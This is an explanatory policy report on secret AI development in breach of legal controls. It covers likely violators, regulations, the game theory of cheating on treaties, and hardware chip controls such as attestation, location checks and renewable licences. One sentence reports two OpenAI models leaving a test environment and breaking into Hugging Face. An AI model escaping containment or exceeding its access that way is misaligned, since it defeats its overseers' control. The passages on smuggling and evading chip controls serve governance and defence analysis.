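# Secret AI development in breach of legal controls: who might attempt it, and whether it could be prevented or found

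## What secret AI development is, who might attempt it, and which rules it would break

Governments have begun to regulate the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier AI, and some legislators and researchers want to stop parts of it altogether. To evade such rules, a state could hide an AI programme from its treaty partners, or a company could train a model on its own premises and conceal it from the regulator or lie about it. Policy researchers disagree about how likely this is, how far such a project could get and whether anyone would find it in time. Their disagreement matters because if a determined party can break a limit in secret, the limit may restrain only those who choose to obey it.

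### Covert projects and lawful secrecy

A covert project is AI development that someone hides from the authorities entitled to know of it and that breaks a law or an agreement. Secrecy that breaks no rule is common in frontier AI. Companies guard their training methods as trade secrets, and governments classify much of their military and intelligence work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 telling US national security agencies to speed up their use of frontier models. Much of the resulting work will stay out of public view, but it is not covert in this sense if it keeps to the law. Several American states draw a similar distinction in their statutes by excluding lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, according to a comparison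 by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Someone who continues forbidden research and publishes the results, perhaps out of conviction, is defying the rule openly, so detecting the breach is not a problem.

Whether a project is covert therefore depends on who has agreed to which rules. A classified programme in a country that has signed no agreement is lawful as far as other countries are concerned. The same programme would become covert once a treaty limiting such work took effect for that country. Chips bought in breach of a foreign export law are harder to classify, because the seller or middleman has broken that law but the training may be legal where it takes place.

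Projects also differ in what they hide. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. To catch an unauthorised data centre, the authorities have to locate it. An unauthorised training run may happen at a declared site, meaning a data centre whose location and owner the authorities already know, so they have to find out what its chips are doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds forbidden research, meaning experiments on better training methods, which can be small enough to go unnoticed at declared or undeclared sites.

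### What frontier AI is made from

Writers on AI policy usually name data, algorithms and compute as the three inputs to AI development. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) calls them the AI triad. Data is the material a model learns from, and algorithms are the methods it learns by. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models, which in practice means many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Developers also need skilled people to do the research and electricity to run the chips.

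Only some of this leaves traces an outsider could see. Scher judges that chips and data centres are the only input with a notable physical footprint. A large data centre uses a lot of power and turns nearly all of it into heat. Wasil and colleagues list the traces such a centre leaves: cooling equipment and heat in satellite images, unusual consumption on the electricity grid, shipments in customs records, and large payments for hardware. They also warn that energy readings are coarse and may reveal only large violations. Frontier projects are very expensive, so they also leave a financial trail, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching purchases of raw materials, chips and data centre components.

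Algorithms and data are information that fits on a disk. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, so they spread without any physical shipment.

People fall somewhere in between. They have careers, colleagues and travel records, and few have the relevant expertise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of experts able to contribute to frontier AI, chip design or chip manufacture at hundreds to thousands. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for the researchers who matter, within a range that runs from the technical staff of the leading companies to every software engineer in the world. A small pool helps investigators, but perhaps not for long. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have estimated that AI systems could do all AI research by 2028,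 according to the Institute for Progress (2026), a US think tank. Once they can, Scher concludes, a hidden research effort will no longer need experts, only chips.

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, and the total for a training run measures how much compute went into the model. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is an amount of computing power equal to that of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Analysts use H100e to add up chips of different makes and measure a site's total computing capacity.

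An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, a typical share, a server with eight H100s completes about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and reaches 10²¹ FLOP in under four days. The same server would need nearly a thousand years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several American state laws begin to apply. A data centre with 100,000 H100e would get there in about a month. Legislators like compute thresholds (legal limits set in chips or in training operations) because they therefore cover only a handful of very large developers.

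### Who might attempt it

Scher works with three kinds of potential violator, and they have little in common.

Scher imagines a government that is highly competent at security, may own secret data centres, and runs an AI programme without the verifying authorities suspecting that it exists. He calls this a secret Manhattan Project for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board. Such a state can pay for chips and power without answering to shareholders or customers, classify the work, and control who enters its territory. Its likely motive is rivalry. Wasil and colleagues describe a race in which each party hopes to be first, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to cheat as well. However, foreign intelligence services also watch this kind of state most closely.

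**An established company** already has the experts and large amounts of compute, but the authorities know it exists. Scher's examples are OpenAI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the start-up Prime Intellect, and he describes such firms as highly competent at AI and generally law-abiding. Their motive would be commercial, because private capital pays for almost all frontier development, as Bernabei and colleagues point out, and a firm that pauses while its competitors secretly continue stands to lose its position. Under a ban on frontier research, a company could still serve its existing models to customers. This permitted work would look much like the forbidden work, so inspectors would have difficulty telling them apart.

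**Small groups and lone researchers.** Scher describes these as rogue academics and others with modest resources, who may be motivated by ideology. If they make any progress, he expects it to come slowly through the contributions of many individuals, or through a new approach to AI. They could never afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. But he thinks no known method could reliably detect a cluster as small as eight H100-equivalent chips worldwide.

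Verification (gaining justified confidence that another party is keeping the rules) requires different work for each of the three kinds of developer. For a known company, it means agreeing on monitoring and inspections and then carrying them out. For a hidden state project or an unknown group, somebody first has to discover that there is anything to inspect. The categories can overlap, for instance if a government placed its secret programme inside a known company.

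### Which rules are in force

As of December 2026, the binding rules on frontier AI are mostly disclosure requirements and export controls on chips. The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law are in force. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal framework for testing new models is formally voluntary. Bans on developing the most powerful systems have only been proposed, and no international agreement limits AI development.

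The EU has the strongest enforcement powers of any of these regimes. Its AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and Bernabei and colleagues give the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of the most advanced models must address dangers that include cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Those providers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and impose fines, according to Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and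 that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

Inspectors still have to know where to look. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao recounts that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The Commission now runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, which partly addresses his complaint.

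California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The Illinois act starts on the same day as New York's and is the first to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though Davis Wright Tremaine dates the audits themselves from 2028. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the operation count includes any later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and that New York exempts academic research at accredited universities.

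Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also account, to a limited degree, for models they use only in-house. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal in November 2026, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

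*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as an approach in which the state trusts companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check. None of this limits what a company may build. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that nothing sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. A developer that wanted to break these laws in secret would leave something out of a report.

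Congress has yet to enact a comprehensive federal framework, as Morrison Foerster noted in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report plans for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. A company that declines breaks no law, and the Congressional Research Service counts this among the order's possible gaps in coverage.

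The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than the text suggests. The same research service reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. When he wrote in October, the administration had not released the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Companies may well know more, but outsiders cannot tell what would breach an unpublished framework.

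Export controls are older and stricter. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China and some other destinations. These rules limit who may have the chips but not what the owner may train on them. The typical breach is diversion, which means moving chips from a permitted buyer or use to a forbidden one. Smugglers now do this as a business. The Institute for Progress wants Congress and the Commerce Department to close gaps in the controls and to keep track of where American chips are sold.

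### Which rules are only proposals

The most sweeping proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, that could easily be modified to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy such systems and would pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules. After that, developers would need federal approval before deployment, which amounts to a licence. Individuals who tried to get round the ban could face 20 years in prison, a penalty that the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing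 nuclear weapons. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

Proposals for international limits are further from adoption. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would cap computing power and restrict research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies made a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The Institute for Progress examines this request at length.

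So as of December 2026, there are few laws that a covert project could break. A state that trained an enormous model in secret would violate no treaty, and a lone researcher with eight chips would fall far below every threshold. Current law applies mainly to large companies that conceal what they must report and to traders who divert chips. Most of the debate about covert projects concerns limits that do not exist yet, and is meant to help decide whether they would be worth enacting.

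### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how much compute someone could hide. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem a verification system would face. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think inspections could help find undeclared clusters. But they think inspections are less useful when developers use distributed training, which spreads one training run over many separate groups of chips.

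Another approach relies less on finding chips and more on controlling them, through built-in functions that report on or limit their use. Advocates of these hardware-enabled mechanisms argue that the restrictions stay with the chip wherever it goes, while sceptics object that the party holding the chip has a reason to tamper with it and may be a government. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet determined how well some of these mechanisms work in practice.

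A third dispute is over how little compute dangerous work requires, because a threshold won't prevent work that can be done below it. Scher cites an analysis of the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100e for about half of the algorithmic innovations behind them. He also cites industry researchers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail at scale. If they are right, a project small enough to hide may make little progress.

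Wasil and colleagues want warning signs that are reliable and that appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective means of finding a covert project, and both have long records in other fields. To stop a project once it was found, other governments would still have to agree on what they had found and be willing to act on it. Wasil and colleagues leave for future work the question of how governments should respond.

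## The view that secret projects would defeat any legal limit

Some critics of AI treaties think a limit that a rival can break in secret is worse than no limit, because it binds only the side that obeys it. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that nations "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is threatened. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control partly because "Beijing intends to cheat and use the tools to create differentiated advantage".

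### The argument from mutual distrust

The argument starts from how valuable a forbidden AI system could be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". The argument does not need a claim this strong. If an AI system somewhat better than the rules allow helps its owner in war, espionage or trade, governments have a reason to want one.

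Each government also knows that its rival has the same reason, so a government that would keep the limit if the other side did may break it as a precaution. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chip controls, describes the known criticism that AI agreements would be unstable because the parties would be tempted to defect and get ahead in the race.

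Inspection could calm these suspicions, but the sceptics think AI work is much harder to observe than nuclear work. McBride and Thierer point out that nuclear weapons often need parts that are scarce, very expensive or too bulky to move easily. To check an AI system, inspectors would probably need deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and neither companies nor governments are likely to grant it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) adds that developers work inside commercial clouds, where outsiders can hardly monitor them or respond in time. Dodge and Hochberg observe that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". (By their own disclosure, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this passage.)

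Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes the difficulty more carefully. Daley thinks a large training run is fairly visible, but the cluster it runs on may also serve customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector checking that no run exceeds the limit could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Fearing this, the inspected government restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance, and the other side asks for more access. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

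If both sides expect cheating and neither can rule it out, the side that obeys falls behind. Dodge and Hochberg think the United States would be that side, because American law would enforce a treaty against American companies while Communist Party officials made sure Chinese companies ignored it. As evidence, they cite past violations by Germany and the Soviet Union. The argument also applies to purely domestic law, because a country that restrains its own developers is exposed to a foreign rival whether or not the two have signed an agreement.

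### Keep a lead, or restrict more

McBride and Thierer conclude that the United States should talk to other countries about AI safety but accept no binding limits. They quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who sees "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead" of rivals that do not plan to stop. Dodge and Hochberg would also deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea advanced chips, cloud access, software and talent, while the United States moves as fast as it can.

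Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, talent and electricity don't lend themselves to inspections or ceilings, but the policy of denial has a similar problem because it depends on knowing where the chips go. Denial has the advantage of needing no access to Chinese territory, but they concede that nobody enforces the current controls strictly enough to close the routes for diversion.

They also cite estimates that the West's hold over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. The essayist Gwern asks in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* what the winner is supposed to do with that time, and what good it is to come first and "then stand by while they catch up". A leader could use its advantage to stop everyone else, but Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals would see this coming and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue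 in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that states can steal AI companies' secrets so easily that a country racing ahead would pull its rival along.

Others share this distrust and want stricter limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), makes verification central because the parties do not trust each other, and it limits research as well as compute. A rule that covers only large data centres leaves researchers free to find methods that need less compute, and a covert project could use whatever they publish.

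This objection came up when the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group proposes that the United States and China monitor large data centres, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter on the announcement warned that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wanted legal restrictions on sharing such knowledge, like those the US government placed on military radar, and ideally a ban on AI laboratories and on training new researchers.

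Another participant objected that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories to enforce secrecy, both governments would learn of the efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy would keep the discovery from companies and small groups, but the two governments would still have to trust each other. Another reply added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

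Which policy looks better depends largely on what one fears. A lead in AI offers some protection against Chinese dominance, but little against an AI that nobody can control, because it only determines who builds such an AI first.

### What a cheat would have to achieve

A rival that cheated would beat the honest side only if it kept its project hidden for long enough and the project got far enough in that time to matter. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10% in its scenario, but this is the group's own judgement and assumes heavy monitoring.

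A reader of the group's blog objected that China would gain even if its covert project failed, because the agreement would have slowed the United States. That gives China a reason to sign but little reason to cheat, because it would get the same slowdown by complying and would risk losing it if anyone discovered a covert project.

The economist Gan (2026) models the timing in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because most of its early progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. If the leader discovers the breach and restarts before then, it is still ahead. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to remove the incentive to cheat.

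Even a follower that escapes detection for the whole pause may not win. In Gan's calculation, the follower overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. Cheating succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead decisively, such as against its rival before either reaches that level. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chooses others for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

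The model's assumptions also favour the cheat, because the follower can run its entire national programme in secret. A real covert project would probably have fewer chips. Gan assumes that the pace of a country's own research rises with the square root of its compute. On that assumption, a project with a hundredth of the chips would do its own research at a tenth of the speed.

In other respects Gan's results support the sceptics. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a breach that starts later takes less time to succeed. If the follower complies for two years before cheating, it needs only 5.7 months to catch up. If it had as much compute as the leader and could no longer learn from the leader's work, a breach at the outset would take 4.4 months. Between countries of equal capability, the one that cheats is ahead at once, and the only question is how large a lead it needs.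 Distrust is therefore a stronger objection to a long pause between close rivals than to a short one with a clear leader.

How fast a covert project must advance also depends on whether declared projects may keep advancing. In *AI 2040*, declared projects continue until a pause in 2035, so a covert one has to advance faster than they do. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, argues in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. Under a complete halt, even a slow project would eventually overtake the declared ones if it stayed hidden for enough years, which makes secrecy a bigger problem for bans than for slowdowns.

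Choussat and Khoja question the claim that AI work is too hard to observe. They propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of computer use. Their proposal avoids much of Daley's dilemma by accepting that secrets will leak, on the grounds that states can steal them anyway. The inspectors would see only the companies they were sent to, so Choussat and Khoja rely on counting chips to find projects elsewhere.

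Some governments may have no interest in being inspected. Daley notes that a leader expecting a lasting monopoly would gain nothing from an arrangement that warned its rivals. Monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint if the leader has none.

### Whether frightened governments would cheat

The argument so far assumes that each government would want to cheat if it could get away with it. Katzke and Futerman dispute this for superintelligence. They argue that if a race to build it could bring war, a system nobody controls, or the collapse of a country's own political order, an informed government would prefer that nobody build it. They call this a trust dilemma because each side is better off cheating only if the other is cheating too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each is better off cheating whatever the other does.

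The difference affects how good verification has to be. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 10, a mutual race at 1, cheating an honest partner at 2 and being cheated at 0. If *p* is the probability that the other side is complying, restraint is worth 10*p* and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so inspectors could miss a lot and still give each side enough confidence to comply.

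Yet Katzke and Futerman also describe a government that fears the technology but builds it anyway. It sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, going ahead is the smaller risk. So a government's fear of the technology doesn't remove the need for verification, because its fear of a rival can be greater.

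A further objection is that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and then have the same incentive to break it. A government that cheated would only have to build something a little better than the rules allow, not the superintelligence that everyone fears. If the limit is well below the danger level, that step may be fairly safe. This is a good reply to Katzke and Futerman, who treat the choice as superintelligence or nothing. But a small step probably brings a small advantage, and to gain a decisive one, the government may have to risk the danger that led it to sign. Fear would then deter an all-out secret race more than minor breaches, although a government could misjudge where the danger begins.

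Gan's example shows how much the incentive to cheat depends on what governments value. He gives strategic control a value of 4 and all other benefits of survival a value of 1. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if one side cheats alone and 10% if both comply. After costs, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and mutual compliance 2.5, so both sides have an incentive to cheat. If the lone cheat's risk rose above 34% with nothing else changed, compliance would be worth more. If the two values were swapped, so that survival counted for 4 and control for 1, compliance would be worth more even at the original 20% risk, by 3.85 to 3.2. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of these values.

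Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the response to cheating. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, a leader that catches its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months, once safety research has made a race less deadly.

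Both governments also might not become frightened enough, or not at the same time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay, doubts that China would accept such an invasive agreement to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The essay describes China as a confident power, perhaps eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries. In the discussion below the essay, its author added that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts who disagree with each other to learn that AI development had become dangerous.

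## The view that limits should be built into AI chips

Some researchers would build limits into AI chips so that governments need to rely less on each other's promises. These limits, known as hardware-enabled mechanisms, have precedents in ordinary products. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that iPhones use functions on the chip to block unauthorised apps. Google uses similar functions to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

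### Why a chip might succeed where a law fails

A law against dangerous AI development works mainly by threatening punishment. The threat is effective only if someone can discover the breach, prove who committed it and penalise them. Present rules do little to reveal hidden breaches. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for the compute they use. None of them has an independent technical way to check those figures.

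Punishment also deters only those who fear it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) want controls for situations "where conventional deterrence fails", because the actors are terrorists indifferent to punishment or states powerful enough to resist it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect hardware to be most valuable where the parties cannot trust legal remedies.

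A control inside the chip acts at the moment of use. If a chip can't start its next block of work without permission, the owner has to request it whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Violators would therefore have to come to the authorities to keep using the chip, whereas under an ordinary law the authorities must go looking for them.

The argument also depends on supply, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but has to get its chips from a supplier. O'Gara and colleagues describe a supply chain that depends on a few companies, including Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for production and the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that make the chips. They cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so rules for these chips could leave almost all other electronics unaffected. In *How to not build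 AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that checking compliance would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate. If governments required the controls to be built in at the factory, any new chips a covert project bought would already contain them, wherever it hid its data centre.

Built-in limits work only for chips made after the requirement begins. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because a few factories make virtually all high-end chips. Meanwhile, O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without controls keeps growing. A country that makes its own advanced chips could also leave the controls out. Hardware limits would therefore constrain a smuggler or a company more than a state with its own chip factories.

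The controls would not replace law, because a government would still have to require them, or reward chipmakers for adding them, and decide which uses to forbid. CNAS adds that the authorities would still have to track who owns the chips and, where necessary, inspect them for tampering.

### Controls that report

Most of the proposals start from attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of its identity, state, location or work. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave it, and the verifier holds a matching public key. When the chip records a fact about itself, such as which control software it is running, it signs the record with the private key. The verifier can then use the public key to confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

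A developer could use attestation to prove things about a model without handing it over. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress, gives the example of a chip attesting that a model has passed an evaluation while revealing nothing else. But these signed statements cover only the chips that report. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could disclose part of a training run and conceal the rest, so a verifier also has to know which chips took part.

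Location verification combines attestation with timing. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip's signed reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back. A chip whose reply arrives after *t* milliseconds is therefore at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a landmark in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within the calculated distance of each one.

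A slow reply proves much less, because internet traffic often takes a roundabout route. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements fail to rule that out. Even a precise result would not show who is using the chip or for what. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, add that the method reveals little about chips while they are being shipped or stored. They also stress that it detects violations but does not stop them, so officials must still investigate and act.

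Usage metering measures how much work a chip does. A meter could record arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy use or clock cycles, which are the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. O'Gara and colleagues report the argument that clock cycles are a good single measure because they are fairly easy to track, are less at risk of tampering and closely follow the number of operations in training. Signed readings would let a regulator check a developer's claim that a training run stayed below a compute threshold.

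A regulator can learn little from one chip's reading alone. An H100 performs about 10²¹ operations in a month of training, and a chip that spent the month serving customers could show a similar number of clock cycles. The regulator also needs to know whether the chip was used alone or with 100,000 others, and for what. Software can help identify what the chip was used for. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power use and network traffic, though only where the data centre's operators cooperated.

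### Controls that restrict

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips to exchange data very quickly, and limits on networking would cap how many can do so. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set" design, in which the chips in one group, or pod, communicate at full speed with each other but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari mentions a version, prompted by a US Commerce Department request for comment, that would allow less than one gigabyte per second beyond the pod. In a more flexible design, chips would check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed to connect.

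If such a limit holds, the regulator knows the size of the largest group of chips that could have trained a model together at full speed. A pod of 256 H100s, for instance, would need about 31 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The owner could still use the pod for research or for running existing models, and the regulator could not tell which from the limit alone. The limit would also become less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections between pods. O'Gara and colleagues expect advances in distributed training to weaken networking limits considerably, but to affect location checks and licences less.

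A renewable licence is a signed digital message that authorises one particular chip to do a set amount of work. A meter on the chip deducts the work as it happens, and when the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another licence. Ansari describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Researchers call this approach offline licensing because the chip checks the signature itself and does not need a constant connection to the regulator.

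*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building an off-switch into the chip's own circuitry, so that controls would hold up better if chips were stolen or diverted. Ansari explains that the design uses thousands of small security blocks, each of which needs regular authorisation and controls a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100.

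A licence is useful mainly because the owner has to keep renewing it. Before each renewal, the issuer can ask for a location check, a meter reading or proof that the developer has carried out a safety test. The licence does not show what the owner did with the chip, and within its allowance the owner can use the chip for forbidden work as easily as for permitted work.

### A chip whose licence lapses

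CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a reported smuggling case that shows what a licence could add. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before the chips went to China.

The export rules offered little protection at the sale. Exporters check buyers against the Entity List, the US government's blacklist of organisations. But according to CNAS, anyone can typically set up a shell company within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover its activities and add it to the list. The inspection did not help either, because the chips were still where they were supposed to be. The purely legal rule failed when the chips left the country after the inspectors had gone, because nobody with authority over the chips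 was watching and they would work just as well in China. From then on, the law could only punish the people responsible, if someone traced the shipment.

Suppose instead that each chip had needed a new licence after every 30 days' worth of work, and that the issuer required a location check before each renewal. The sale and the inspection would have gone exactly as before, and the chips would have passed the location check while they were in Malaysia. Once in China, they would have been too far away to answer a Malaysian landmark quickly enough. The issuer would have refused the renewal, and the chips would have become extremely slow after using up their remaining allowance. Investigators would have learned from the failed check which buyer to look at, even if nobody had suspected the company beforehand.

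If the chips were H100s, a full 30-day allowance would have given the new owner about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fortieth of the 10²⁶ at which the American state laws begin to apply. If the chips had not needed licences, they could have reached 10²⁶ in a little over three years. A smaller allowance would reduce what a smuggler gains, but honest owners would have to renew more often. The example assumes that the controls keep working while the smuggler has the chips, which is the most disputed point about them.

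Attestation might have helped in a more recent case. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the American server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas stood in for servers that had already left. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works. A replica would also lack the original chips' private keys, so it could not have signed a reply to the inspectors.

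### FlexHEG

A chip takes years to design and bring into wide use, and by then governments may want different rules. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are meant to solve this by combining many of these functions in one programmable unit. Petrie and colleagues developed the proposal for ARIA, a British government research agency.

A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world and could read the data and instructions passing in both directions. A sealed enclosure would protect the processor and the chip. If someone tried to break in, the enclosure would cause the private keys to be erased, so the unit could no longer sign statements. Designers could also make the unit respond by burning out microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) specifies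 that the guarantee processor must be fast enough to perform its checks and have a reliable clock for rules that depend on time.

Governments could change the rules through software updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring the guarantee processor to install an update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and to block the chip otherwise. The rules could be fairly elaborate. For example, a chip could require capability tests on a model during training and stop the training if the score rose too high.

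FlexHEG could also let a country prove its compliance without revealing much else. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP. The guarantee processors in a data centre would each record their chip's share of a run, then combine the records. The other side would receive only a signed statement that the total was below the limit. The processors could also certify that no run above the limit had ever taken place on their chips. This would ease Daley's worry that inspectors checking a training limit would learn how much computing power a country could mobilise.

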